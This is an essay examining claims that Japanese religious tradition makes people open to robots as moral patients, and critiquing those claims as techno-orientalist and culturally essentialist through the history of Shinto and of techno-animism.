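# Cultural essentialism and techno-orientalism in debates about the moral status of AI

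## The claim that Japan is naturally open to robot persons

Philosophers who ask whether a robot or an AI system could ever matter morally often bring up Japan. They say, roughly, that Japanese people take easily to robots because they grow up in a religious culture in which spirits live in rocks, trees and tools. Europeans and Americans, they add, inherited a sharp line between human beings and everything else and could learn from the Japanese. Engineers, anthropologists and journalists say much the same. Critics answer that this account treats a whole culture as uniform and unchanging, and gets the history wrong. Which side has the better case depends largely on which part of the account is in dispute, because evidence for one part may not support another.

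Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot hero Astro Boy, said that the Japanese do not set man apart as a superior creature and that "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us", including insects and rocks. He said Westerners have doubts about robots as pseudo-humans, whereas in Japan there is "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". Joi Ito (2018), in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, quotes the remark without a date or source and interprets it as a comment on Buddhism and robots.

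Ito, a Japanese technologist who then directed the MIT Media Lab, wrote the essay for *Wired*. Its main explanation is religious, and Ito heard it from a professor, whose name Ito has forgotten, at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s. The professor credited Japan's success with robots to Shinto and showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was treated as a colleague. This was contrasted with the Luddites, the nineteenth-century workers who smashed automated looms. Ito also points to slavery, arguing that Western societies enslaved people on an industrial scale, that the powerful have feared revolt ever since, and that this fear may now affect how they think about robots.

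Ito then goes much further than Tezuka, arguing that human beings have made themselves a privileged class and used that privilege to exploit everything else, so it is time to ask "what, if any, rights robots deserve". Ito, a follower of Shinto who admits to the bias, thinks belief systems often dismissed as primitive might be a good place to start.

Shinto is the Japanese religious tradition centred on shrines and on kami, the gods or sacred powers that people honour there. A kami may be a named deity from the myths or the power of a particular mountain or tree. Historians disagree about how old Shinto is and whether it formed a single religion for most of its history. Japan has no official religion, and its postwar constitution separates religion from the state, so Ito is mistaken in calling Shinto the official national religion.

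Animism means the attribution of spirit, life or personhood to things that are not human, though authors differ on which of these they mean. Anthropologists popularized the term "techno-animism" for its extension to machines. In *Robot Companions*, a chapter critical of the idea, Fabio Gygi summarizes how some anthropologists have presented it. They argue that an "animist unconscious" rooted in native Shinto beliefs lets Japanese people attribute life to robots, and that machines therefore become allies rather than the threats they are in Euro-American fiction.

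In *‘Rinri’* (2006), the most careful statement from a supporter, Naho Kitano tried to explain why robots are so well received in Japan. Kitano writes that the sun, the moon, mountains and trees each have a spirit or god, and that this belief later spread to everyday objects. In pre-modern Japan, people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when it was believed to gain its own spiritual existence. People still bring worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning, and some take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005, the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine and prayed for robot safety and the success of the robot industry.

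Kitano connects this to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she interprets as concerning harmony in relationships more than individual conscience. On this view, a robot can become part of the ethical order through its owner. If the owner treats it properly, people expect it to behave well in return. Kitano concludes that society may accept autonomous robots easily because people believe they have spirits.

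People who repeat Kitano's argument tend to omit two of her qualifications. The first is that Japan is not uniform, and that her paper uses "the West" only as a point of comparison. The second, which bears directly on moral status, is a warning against confusing the spirit of an object with the inner life that robots have in Western science fiction. In her account, the spirit belongs with the owner, and the robot has its identity only while the owner is using it.

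Japanese robot engineers tend to make this claim with few qualifications. *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), by Makoto Kureha (2021), collects their statements. Eiji Nakano attributed the Japanese affinity for robots to the country's forest culture, in which people tend to think that things, too, have souls. Minoru Asada wrote that the Japanese sense a soul in desks and cups and so have little trouble with the idea that a robot has a heart. Kohei Ogawa, who designed an android that preaches in a Buddhist temple, told the BBC that Japanese people can see a god in any object. In *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People* (2011), Atsuo Takanishi, whose laboratory helped build the robot Kiyomori, lists a "unique religious view" among the sources of Japan's humanoid robots.

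The claim also has a Buddhist version. Frederik Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, describes how the roboticist Masahiro Mori's research led him to Buddhism and its teaching that the Buddha-nature is in all things, not only in sentient beings. Gray (2026), in a thesis on human-robot coexistence in Japan, reports that practitioners still often invoked Shinto reverence for the spirits in things and Buddhist interconnectedness to explain their work.

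### From friendly robots to moral patients

Most of these statements concern the acceptance of robots rather than their moral status. They are about whether people will buy robots, work beside them and let them into the house. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a borrowed chair wrongs the chair's owner. Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient. A moral patient, such as a dog, need not be a moral agent, meaning a being whom others can fairly praise or blame.

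David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, brought Japan into the argument about moral status in his book *Robot Rights* (2018). According to Kureha, Gunkel was criticising a set of principles from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which class robots as tools, though very special ones, and always hold humans responsible for a robot's behaviour. Gunkel objected that this view seems right within Western culture but not everywhere, and that treating it as a universal truth is ethnocentric. His counterexample was Japan, where in 2011 the city of Nanto gave a family register to Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a seal, which suggests it was not treated as merely a tool. The example has since become a standard one in the debate. *Robots and Rights*, Schroeder's review of recent positions, for example, discusses Gunkel's book, the British principles and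 robots in the Japanese family register in turn.

Gunkel had his own reasons to welcome the counterexample. He defends a relational view, on which a being's moral status depends on how we relate to it rather than on inner properties such as consciousness. In a 2022 interview with the Sentience Institute, *David Gunkel on robot rights*, he called AI ethics "distinctly western" in its methods and recommended learning from African, Indigenous and Confucian thought. He also warned that such borrowing can itself become Orientalism if scholars turn to other traditions only to take what helps their own projects.

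Other writers on AI ethics have used the Japanese material with fewer reservations. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) quotes Ito's line about spirits in rocks and tools and presents it as a whole moral system in which humans are not special. Connor Wright (2021), in *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, summarised another of Kitano's papers for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and called the result "a beautiful sight", but kept her point that a tool's spirit does not make the tool a subject. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) were more cautious in *Global AI Ethics*, a review of more than 800 academic works. They report the theory that Shinto may explain why robots such as Sony's dog AIBO were welcomed so easily, but note that many ethnographers think this picture of happy coexistence is incomplete.

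### The argument in four claims

Kureha divides the praise of techno-animism into an observation, an explanation and an evaluation. The observation is that Japanese people, unlike Westerners, have an animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts. The explanation is that this difference comes from traditional, especially religious, views of nature and animals. The evaluation is that the Japanese attitude is better suited to the society of the future than the Western attitude.

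This division works well for the debate Kureha had in view, which was about how people and machines should live together. It does not yet reach moral status. The Japanese attitude could suit the future perfectly, by making it easier to staff factories and nursing homes with machines, and robots could still be things that nobody can wrong. To get an argument about moral status, one has to add a step from spirit to moral status and then draw the conclusion for everyone else. The full argument has four claims:

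1. Japanese people see spirit in robots and are friendly to them.
2. Their religious tradition explains this.
3. Seeing spirit in a thing grants it moral status.
4. Others should therefore accept that robots can be moral patients.

Ito comes closest to holding all four claims. Kitano defends the observation and the explanation, but her remarks about the owner's role make it harder to infer moral status from them.

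To confirm that Japanese people see spirit in robots and are friendly to them, a researcher would first have to define "the Japanese." Kureha points out that supporters of the claim rarely do this, leaving unclear whether they include the people of Hokkaido and Okinawa, where different cultures developed, or the foreigners who live in Japan now. The claim is also that Japanese people differ from others, so answers from Japan alone could not confirm it. Supporters draw this comparison in different ways. Kitano, who focuses on Shinto, contrasts Japan with the West, while the anthropologist Takuji Okuno, who focuses on Buddhism, contrasts East Asia with Western Europe.

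The word "spirit" is also unsettled, since it can mean a mind, life, or something divine. Among supporters, Okuno leans towards life and mind, while the ethnologist Tadao Umesao leans towards gods. A questionnaire about one of these would not measure the others.

People can see a spirit in an object without being friendly to it. Kureha cites a 2016 study by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues of children who abused a robot. The children saw it as more like a human being than a machine but abused it anyway, out of curiosity, for fun or because others told them to. Japanese folklore also includes *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a soul after long use and may then curse people. The observation therefore needs separate evidence that people see a spirit in robots and that they are friendly to them.

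Defenders of the religious explanation need historical evidence as well as surveys, because they would have to show that the tradition really contained the attitude in question and that people today have it because of the tradition. Writers on the subject also point to other causes, including the mechanical dolls of the Edo period (1603–1868) and comics such as *Astro Boy*, and Takanishi himself gives both a place beside religion. For the factory robots of the 1980s, Kureha mentions lifetime employment, since workers who could not lose their jobs to a machine had less reason to hate it. Umesao, Okuno and Kitano all treat spirits in artefacts as a later extension of spirits in nature, yet stories of the *tsukumogami*, or haunted objects, go back at least to the Muromachi period, which ended in the sixteenth century. Defenders have to say whether friendly attitudes to robots come from beliefs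 about spirits in nature or from the *tsukumogami* stories, because the two predict different feelings.

No survey or chronicle could establish by itself that seeing spirit in a thing gives it moral status. The spirit would have to be something that can be wronged. If it exists only in the bond between tool and owner, as Kitano describes it, then mistreating the tool might wrong nobody except the owner. If moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to feel, then people must also be right about the spirit they see, and that spirit must be able to feel. On a relational view, a settled practice of treating robots as fellow beings might be enough, but its defenders must still say which relationships count and why. Michael Dello-Iacovo, who interviewed Gunkel for Sentience Institute, mentioned research there in which people who believed that artificial beings can have spirits also gave them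 more moral consideration. That finding describes people's attitudes and does not establish what robots are owed.

Concluding from Japanese practice that people elsewhere should treat robots the same way requires a further premise. Gunkel himself invokes David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", so a legislature's power to give robots rights does not show that it should. A defender could argue that the Japanese view is correct, or that there are independent reasons to prefer it. The weaker conclusion that not all cultures believe "robots are only tools" needs no such premise. One real counterexample would establish it, whatever its religious origins. Gunkel's reply to the British principles, in Kureha's account, requires only this weaker conclusion, while Ito's call for a spiritual dialogue with all things requires the stronger one.

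## What techno-orientalism and cultural essentialism mean

Critics of the four claims tend to accuse the people who make them of orientalism, essentialism, or both. These are different faults, and a person can commit either without the other, though writers often treat the two words as synonyms.

Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, gave "orientalism" its critical meaning in *Orientalism* (1978). Said argued that generations of European and American scholars, novelists and officials had described "the East" as uniformly irrational and static, the opposite of a rational, progressing West. He thought this habit "has less to do with the Orient than it does with 'our' world", since writers used the contrast to define the West. The theorist Naoki Sakai later pointed out that the lands from the Middle East to the Far East have hardly any religion, language or culture in common,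 and form "the Orient" only because Westerners set them apart from themselves.

In Said's examples, Asia mostly belongs to the past. By the 1980s this image no longer fit Japan, whose companies were taking sales from American carmakers. *Techno-orientalism* (Morley and Robins, 1992) named the newer habit of placing Japan in the future, and their 1995 book, *Spaces of Identity*, developed the idea. Morley and Robins attributed Western unease to the reasoning that if the future is technological, and technology has become Japanese, then the future is Japanese too.

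Later scholars widened the term beyond Japan. *Technologizing Orientalism*, Roh, Huang and Niu's introduction to a 2015 collection of essays, defines techno-orientalism as imagining Asia and Asians in "hypo- or hypertechnological terms", that is, as short of technology or saturated with it. Its first example is Dr. Fu Manchu, the villain the British novelist Sax Rohmer introduced in 1912. In one episode Fu Manchu kidnaps European engineers because China lacks their skills, and in another he commands all the resources of science. The contradiction didn't put readers off, because he threatened the West in both roles.

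Cultural essentialism, which can concern any culture, is the mistake of treating a culture as having a fixed, shared and sharply bounded nature that explains what its members think and do. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, the philosopher Uma Narayan (1998) criticised it among her fellow feminists. Many had stopped generalising about "all women", but some then generalised just as freely about "Western" and "Third World" women. Narayan also argued that some forms of cultural relativism rest on the same picture of cultures. Gunkel's complaint about the British robot principles comes close to essentialism, and Narayan's criticism applies if his reader concludes that Western culture holds one view of robots and Japanese culture another.

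The political theorist Phillips (2010), in *What's wrong with essentialism?*, distinguishes four meanings of the word. The first is attributing a trait to everyone in a group, as in "Asians are community-oriented". The second is attributing the trait to the group itself, so that "culture" is treated as the cause of whatever people do. The third, common in political movements, is talking about a group as though it had a single will. The fourth is policing membership, when insiders or outsiders tell someone who lacks the supposed trait that she does not really belong. Phillips thinks this policing is the most clearly wrong of the four, and that much of the rest is a matter of degree.

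Thomas Ramge's 2018 book *Who's Afraid of AI?*, as quoted in Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age*, describes robots as enemies in Europe, servants in America, colleagues in China and friends in Japan. All four descriptions are essentialist, but only those of China and Japan could be called orientalist. The Goethe-Institut article adds that research might not fully support such strict divisions.

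Orientalism can also be friendly, as when a writer admires a people but is interested in them mainly as a contrast to the West. The blog Green Shinto reposted Ito's essay as *Robot animism* (2019) with an introduction that called for a move away from human-centred thinking and recalled that ancient religions taught people to see themselves as part of the world around them. This is kind to Japan and may be good advice, but it also puts Japan in the familiar role of supplying whatever modern Westerners feel they have lost.

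### From robot-like people to friends of robots

Gygi ends *Robot Companions* by noting the irony that robots have been used to support contrasting images of the Japanese. In the 1980s, foreign commentators used the industrial robot as a metaphor for the Japanese themselves, whom they described as rule-bound and mechanical. Thirty years later, both foreign commentators and Japanese officials were using the humanoid robot to portray the Japanese as friendly animists who make no distinction between people and things.

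The unflattering picture of the Japanese as machine-like had been around for some time. Ueno (1996), in *Japanimation and Techno-Orientalism*, approached it through Japanese animation. A longer version of the essay, published by the Yamagata documentary film festival (YIDFF), mentions the German band Kraftwerk, whose members moved like androids on stage in the 1970s and reportedly imitated the stiff bows and expressionless laughter of Japanese businessmen in Europe. Ueno also quotes Morley and Robins on the Western stereotype of the Japanese as "sub-human", without feeling or emotion.

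Roh and colleagues connect this stereotype to the killing of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whom two white autoworkers beat to death in Detroit in 1982. They argue that the killers saw in Chin the Japanese car industry, unfeeling and efficient, and attacked him as one might smash a machine. Nobody can know that much about the killers' thoughts. Still, the case gives a reason to take the comparison with robots seriously, because people who believe that others lack feelings have less reason to think those others can be wronged.

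The picture of Japan as friendly to robots was well established by the 2000s. In 2005 *The Economist* ran an article on Japanese robots titled "Better than People". *Robot Double*, a chapter on the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, treats the headline as a sign of how baffling Western readers found the Japanese fondness for robots. The chapter cites the journalist Timothy Hornyak and the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan, who had both lived in Japan and attributed this fondness to Buddhist thought and Japanese animism.

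Gygi's chronology is a little too neat, however. In 1983 a writer named Yamamoto suggested that Confucianism had helped robot culture develop in Japan, and the professor who explained Japan's robots to Ito through Shinto did so in the late 1980s. The two pictures overlapped for years, and the balance between them shifted later. Lozano Méndez (2009), in *Corrientes contemporáneas y diversificación del tecno-orientalismo*, finds them still coexisting in the 2000s, with Japan as both a dystopian world of robots and the home of *kawaii*, or cuteness.

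It is easy to hold both pictures at once because they have so much in common. Both present Japan as the place where there is no line between people and machines, though the hostile version lowers people to the level of machines and the friendly one raises machines to the level of people. Both also present the Japanese as all alike, and as whatever Westerners are not. A writer can therefore move from one picture to the other by changing their opinion of the West, without learning anything new about Japan. Someone who is proud of Western individualism will find the missing line sinister, while someone who is tired of individualism will find its absence wise.

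### Japanese authors and the same picture

Several of the claim's main supporters are Japanese, including Kitano, Ito and many of the roboticists Kureha quotes. This seems to complicate the charge of orientalism, which Said aimed at Western authors. Scholars call it self-orientalism when people describe themselves using an outsider's picture of the East.

Japanese authors could also draw on *nihonjinron* (literally "theories of the Japanese"), a genre of writing about what makes the Japanese unique. Kumiko Sato's *How Information Technology Has (Not) Changed Feminism and Japanism* (2004) connects it with cyberpunk, the 1980s science fiction that American novelists often set in a neon-lit Japanese future. According to Roh and colleagues, Sato argues that ideas of Japanese uniqueness had served the empire and lost their standing when Japan surrendered in 1945. In her account, American cyberpunk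 then revived them, because Japanese readers could see in it that foreigners imagined Japan as the future. Sato objects that these ideas treat an unchanging Japanese character as the main reason for the country's economic and technical success. She may overstate cyberpunk's role in the revival, because some of the best-known *nihonjinron* books, such as Takeo Doi's *The Anatomy of Dependence* (1971), are older than cyberpunk.

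Ueno describes the exchange as a two-way mirror. Westerners look at an imaginary Japan and see themselves, while Japanese people use the Western account to explain themselves and so misunderstand themselves too. He calls the figure in the mirror the "Japanoid" and stresses that the term does not refer to actual Japanese people. In his essay for YIDFF, nobody can see the "real" Japan. This weakens his position, because if nobody can describe Japan correctly, it is hard to say what the stereotype gets wrong. A critic does better to assume only that some descriptions are more accurate than others.

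Roh and colleagues are less sure that every such account comes from the West. Tokyo has hosted the International Robot Exhibition every two years since 1973, and they say that Japan's own story of postwar recovery through robotics cannot always be read as borrowed. They leave open whether techno-orientalism is still orientalist once Asians are its main authors. It seems more useful to ask whether an account defines Japan by its difference from the West than to ask about the author's nationality. In the English summary of an article for a German journal, Matsuzaki (2010) writes that many Europeans see humanoid robots as a threat to human-centred institutions, whereas in Japan "this tension is not present". He credits the egalitarian traditions of Buddhist and Shinto thought. His account contrasts Japan with the West in this way, but he adds that people in practice justify their domination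 of nature and technology by hidden human-centred values. Writers who repeat the contrast would do well to include this qualification.

A description of a group can also become partly true when its members apply it to themselves. Phillips cites the anthropologist Gerd Baumann, who studied Southall in London, where officials divided residents into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Baumann thought the scheme seriously misleading, but he concluded that he could not dismiss it as an error because many residents had come to use it themselves. Phillips also describes an experiment in which men and women took the same maths test. The men did better than the women among participants who had been told the test might be biased by gender, but there was no significant difference among those told it was neutral. Similarly, a person in Osaka may tell a researcher that the Japanese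 love robots partly because she has read it all her life.

Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, shows how ideas about Japan can pass back and forth between Japan and Europe. Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?* notes that Kaplan, a European, worked at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris. He helped attach Shinto ideas to the dog. In *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004), which he presented as a preliminary exploration, Kaplan compared aspects of Japanese culture with Western myths and novels about artificial beings, looking for features that might explain why people behave differently towards humanoids. The anthropologists Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok, who discuss Kaplan's role, later used AIBO as an example of a Shinto legacy in Japanese technology. The argument became circular, without anyone needing to act in bad faith, because a Japanese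 company made the dog, a European employee interpreted it through Japanese religion, and European scholars then cited it as evidence about that religion.

In *Technology as Mediation*, the anthropologist Kubo (2010) examined how engineers built the robot dog AIBO and how people lived with it. He explicitly rejected the explanation that Japanese culture sees everything as animate, and attributed the meaning of what AIBO did to the fact that it moved around and ran into things. Gygi retells one of Kubo's scenes, in which an AIBO at an owners' meeting walked up to a traditional paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through the paper. A developer would have blamed a faulty sensor, but the owner put it down to the dog's reckless personality. The owners Kubo studied found AIBO enigmatic but did not think it was alive.

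### A test for generalisations about a culture

Narayan's and Phillips's criticisms suggest four questions to ask about any sentence that generalises about a culture:

1. Does it allow that members of the group differ from one another?
2. Does it allow that the group changes?
3. Does it allow that outsiders have influenced the group?
4. Would its author accept some finding as evidence against it?

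The more often the answer is no, the more essentialist the sentence is. A sentence that scores well can still be false, since being open to correction doesn't make a claim true.

*Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, reports that British respondents to an online survey felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese respondents did. This claim is not essentialist. It compares averages, so it allows for Japanese people who dislike robots and British people who like them, and the paper also reports variation within Britain, where young people expected more of humanoid robots. The claim describes answers given at one time and doesn't explain where the attitudes came from, so it leaves room for change and foreign influence. It is also open to counter-evidence, since another survey by members of the same team found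 the opposite. It would become essentialist if a journalist turned it into "the British fear robots".

A causal claim about religion is harder to judge. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whom Gygi criticises, wrote in 2006 that the Japanese enjoy having robots around "thanks in part to the Shinto perspective that the world is full of kami". The words "in part" allow for other causes, including foreign ones. But "the Japanese" leaves little room for variation, and "the Shinto perspective" suggests that Shinto has had a single, lasting outlook, which historians dispute. Geraci's own paper also reports that many Japanese factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots in the early 1980s, then dropped the ceremonies as robots became numerous and stopped being a novelty. If the robots' sacredness came from a lasting belief about the world, it should not have worn off so quickly.

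Geraci could reply that a ceremony may lapse while the attitude behind it survives. That is possible, but then he would need to say what else would count against the claim. Someone could keep the substance of the claim by asking whether Japanese people who take part in shrine rituals are friendlier to robots than neighbours of the same age and education who do not. This version still treats religion as a cause, but it passes the test because it treats religious practice as varying from person to person and because the answer could be no.

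The third sentence, "The Japanese mind draws no line between persons and things," is a composite, though Tezuka's remark about "quiet acceptance" comes fairly close to it. The phrase "the Japanese mind" treats Japanese people as having one mind, which rules out variation among them. The sentence also specifies no period and leaves no room for anything learned from abroad. Its defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that a Japanese person who finds robots creepy has become westernised, which is the policing of membership that Phillips describes.

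Japanese sources contain counterexamples much older than robots. Gygi recounts the story of the priest Eikan, who in 1082 was walking in worship around a statue of the Buddha Amida when it stepped down from the altar and joined him. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and Amida looked back and told him he was slow. The event is miraculous only to an audience that expects statues to stay where they are.

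### Comparison, and the origins of a claim

There is some reason to worry that a critic could use such a test to forbid all comparison between cultures, because every comparison groups people and leaves out some of their differences. Phillips concedes this, and says that social analysis is impossible without generalisation. She quotes Narayan, who denied that she was asking for "a simple-minded opposition to all generalizations". Narayan asked people to examine how accurate a generalisation is and what political use or risk it carries.

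Phillips accepts some generalisations. She notes that few people object when the police assume that a violent criminal is more likely to be a man than a woman. She opposes blanket restrictions on young people who marry partners from outside the European Union, but would let social workers draw up a list of risk factors for forced marriage. She also warns against denying differences, because the belief that people are all basically the same makes it seem that a minority loses nothing when others expect it to adopt the majority's customs. Researchers can therefore still compare Japan with Britain, but they need further evidence before they attribute a measured difference to "culture", because calling a difference cultural does not show what caused it.

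A more awkward objection is that the picture of Japan as friendly to robots may be true despite its orientalist origins. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, Phillips correctly notes that showing a claim serves a racist or sexist purpose does not refute it. If Japanese people are in fact friendlier to robots than other people are, Western writers' motives for promoting the idea don't change that.

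How much a repeated claim counts as evidence depends on where it came from. Gygi traces one example to a 1993 article in *Colors* magazine about a "Buddhist Monk Machine" at a Yokohama cemetery. Geraci took the example from the magazine, and Jensen and Blok took it from Geraci and used it in an argument about Shinto. A reader who came across the robot in all three publications might count three pieces of evidence for Japanese animism, even though they all describe the same machine. When the Australian journalist Ben Hills had interviewed the robot's designer and the chapel's curator, they had talked about reliability and price. They said that the robot never forgot an anniversary and never made a mistake, and that the service was free.

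## Where the idea of Japanese techno-animism came from

The second of the four claims is that an old religious tradition explains why Japanese people are friendly to robots. This theory is much newer than the tradition, and Kureha could trace it back only to 1973.

That year, the ethnologist Tadao Umesao gave the keynote lecture at a world congress of industrial designers in Kyoto. He told them that animism, which scholars had considered a primitive form of religion, was still alive in Japan. He said that cities were displacing the plants and animals in which the gods had lived, but that the gods had begun to move into buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw decorations on cars and bicycles and putting out rice cakes for the telephone and the television.

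Even in Umesao's account, this change was recent, because televisions didn't exist in the Edo period. The customs also don't show what people believed, since families that hang Christmas wreaths on their cars don't usually think the cars have souls.

The earliest use of the term "techno-animism" that Kureha could find is in a 1983 essay by the anthropologist Takuji Okuno, titled "An Introduction to Techno-Animism" in translation. It is unclear whether Okuno took the idea from Umesao. Okuno, who developed his account in a 2002 book, argued that Christianity taught modern western Europeans to rank human beings above animals and machines, while Buddhism kept East Asians on friendly terms with other creatures. In his view, villagers once talked with the plants, insects and fish around them, and their descendants, who lost that natural world, now see living creatures in robots. He also recommended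 this attitude to his readers, blaming war, terrorism and pollution on a gap between people and machines that he thought techno-animism would help to close.

Umesao's guidebook for foreigners, *Seventy-Seven Keys to the Civilization of Japan*, introduced the word abroad in 1985. That year Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science, made a similar case in *The Culture of Anima*, which the carmaker Mazda published. Yoshida didn't use the new word, and he drew on Shinto rather than Buddhism, which Okuno had relied on. His example was factory workers who named the robots they worked with. He reasoned that everything in the natural environment has a soul, so even things made from natural materials have one. This reasoning applies equally to all objects, so it can't explain why the workers named the robot and not the conveyor belt. Kitano later quoted Yoshida to support her own account. A few years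 after Yoshida's book came out, the professor whom Ito heard at the Honda Foundation told a very similar story.

The American anthropologist Anne Allison then popularised the term with *Millennial Monsters* (2006), a book about Japanese toys and popular culture. She used it to describe how series such as *Pokémon* let spirits, robots and animals share a world. She explained this partly in economic terms, with companies selling goods that seem enchanted and lonely customers finding them healing. Gygi credits her with avoiding generalisations. Many readers have since met the word only through her, and Animate Assembly's *On Shinkai Makoto, Spiritual Imagination and Animation Ecologies*, for instance, says she coined it. Crediting her with the term makes techno-animism look like something a foreign anthropologist discovered in Japan, although a Japanese author had been recommending it under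 that name for more than twenty years.

### Harmony with nature

Okuno's story about robots depends on an earlier story that the Japanese have always lived in harmony with nature. *A deep genealogy of Japanese green nationalism* (Hudson, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea through five writers. The first is Norinaga Motoori, an eighteenth-century physician who spent thirty years studying the *Kojiki*, a chronicle of myths from 712. He concluded that Japan had been a harmonious community with no need of laws until Confucianism and Buddhism arrived from China. Norinaga said little about the natural environment. The geographer Shigetaka Shiga made landscape central to national identity in an 1894 bestseller. He was partly inspired by Samuel Barnett, an Anglican priest from the East End of London who had visited Japan and decided that a love of nature helped its poor forget their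 poverty.

The philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji went further in 1935 and derived national character from climate. Reitan (2017), in *Ecology and Japanese History*, quotes his view that nature in the monsoon zone is so powerful that people give up resisting and fall into "mere passive resignation". His theory is an awkward precursor to the modern claim because it describes resignation to nature rather than friendship with it.

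From the 1980s the philosopher Takeshi Umehara and the pollen scientist Yoshinori Yasuda developed the version of the idea that roboticists now repeat. They argued that Europeans cleared their forests to graze animals, while Japan's warm, wet climate favoured forests and the people protected them. They also argued that climate had made Japanese religion polytheistic and tolerant, and Western religion monotheistic and intolerant. From 1987 to 1995 Umehara headed a national research centre for Japanese studies that Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone had set up, which gave him an influential position from which to promote the theory. Eiji Nakano gave much the same explanation when he attributed the Japanese affinity for robots to "forest culture".

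*Environmental archaeology and eco-nativist discourse in modern Japan* (2025) identifies Umesao's comparative theory of civilisations, first published in 1957, as a key influence on Yasuda. Umesao may therefore have influenced both anthropological writing about gods in machines and Yasuda's archaeological writing about harmony in forests.

Kureha traces the contrast between Japanese and Western views of nature partly to the American historian Lynn White, who in the 1960s blamed the ecological crisis on the Judeo-Christian teaching that human beings should rule nature. In 1974 Masao Watanabe drew the same contrast in the American journal *Science*. Reitan suggests that the idea caught on in Japan around that time because industrialisation had brought pollution diseases and emptied the villages. Several of the writers who praised the old unity with nature also wrote about feeling homeless.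 Reitan also criticises the genre as expressing a "fascist desire" for national community. Whatever these writers' motives were, the accuracy of their historical claims depends on the actual history of Japan's religion and forests.

### How old is Shinto?

Until the 1980s most historians described Shinto as Japan's native religion, which had survived from prehistory alongside Buddhism. In 1981 Toshio Kuroda, a historian of medieval Japan, argued that Shinto did not exist as an independent religion before modern times, and that what people later called Shinto had been a component or extension of Japanese Buddhism. Breen and Teeuwen accept the core of his argument in *An Alternative Approach to the History of Shinto*. They write that ancient Japan had no religion called Shinto, so the "pure Shinto" of modern times was an invention rather than a restoration.

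The history of the word *Shinto* is part of the evidence. Teeuwen (2002), in *From Jindo to Shinto*, examined its earliest uses. The word appears four times in the *Nihon shoki*, an official chronicle of 720, and older scholarship took these passages to show two rival religions side by side. Teeuwen points out that they occur in the story of how Buddhism reached Japan, that a Buddhist monk probably drafted them, and that the word is otherwise very rare in official texts of the time. It referred to shrines and their kami. One passage says that the emperor Kotoku "made light" of them, and a note gives the example of his cutting down a shrine's trees. In a temple document of 788, the kami of Tado speaks through a human medium and laments that being a kami is a punishment for bad karma. A kami that needed Buddhism to rescue it can hardly have stood for a separate faith. According to Teeuwen,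 the modern reading of the word probably first appeared in the fourteenth century, in secret initiations that mixed Buddhist ideas with Chinese cosmology.

In 1868 a new government took power in the emperor's name and physically separated Buddhism from Shinto by banning Buddhist priests, images and rituals from all shrines. Two years later it sent out missionaries to teach Shinto to the public, but found that there was no agreed teaching for them to spread. Breen and Teeuwen report that Shinto thinkers disagreed about which kami belonged in the imperial cult and about what the classical texts taught on life and death. Geraci and others who explain attitudes to robots by "the Shinto perspective" therefore have a problem, because the people assigned to preach Shinto in 1870 could not agree on a single perspective.

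Many of the customs that supporters cite are also younger than they look. About 70 per cent of Japanese people visit a shrine at New Year, but the custom took its present form only in the early twentieth century, out of various local ones. Before 1868, diviners who used Chinese Yin-Yang lore purified building sites, and shrine priests took over the work later, when they needed new income. Much of this fits what the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger called "invented tradition", meaning recent practices or stories that people present as ancient. Kitano's example of New Year prayers for the safety of cars shows that shrines have been good at finding new uses for their rites, but it is poor evidence of what anyone believed a thousand years ago. According to Breen and Teeuwen, most participants today treat the New Year visit as a seasonal festivity, like eating Christmas cake, and it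 has little to do with faith.

### The spiritual intellectuals

Gygi traces the animist Shinto of the robot literature to a group that Susumu Shimazono, a scholar of religion, had called the "spiritual intellectuals" in 1993. They were folklorists, anthropologists and other public figures who, from the 1970s to the 1990s, reconnected Japanese identity with a supposed original religion in which animism played a key part. *Inken Prohl*, a review of the German scholar's 2000 book about the group, lists Umehara, Shin'ichi Nakazawa, Tetsuo Yamaori, Toji Kamata and Yasuo Yuasa among them.

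Umehara wrote of an "ancient Shinto" that went back to the Jomon period, when people in Japan lived mainly by hunting and gathering. He described it as a belief in the spirit of trees, in vitality and in the equality of all beings. The Jomon period ended around 1000 BC, some 1,700 years before the *Kojiki*, so no Japanese text can confirm his account, and Gygi calls most of it speculation. The earliest local records don't support such a peaceful picture either. Gygi cites Edwina Palmer's study of them, which suggests that people first had a violent relationship with the gods and had to pacify them before living alongside them.

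Prohl examined these writings and concluded that it was "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that one could accurately and usefully call animistic, because religion in Japan had changed so often and varied so much by region. This conclusion is about a shared system, so it is compatible with a village honouring a particular tree or a craftsman thinking his saw had a spirit. But such scattered cases are not enough to support the animist explanation of modern attitudes, which is supposed to apply to the Japanese in general.

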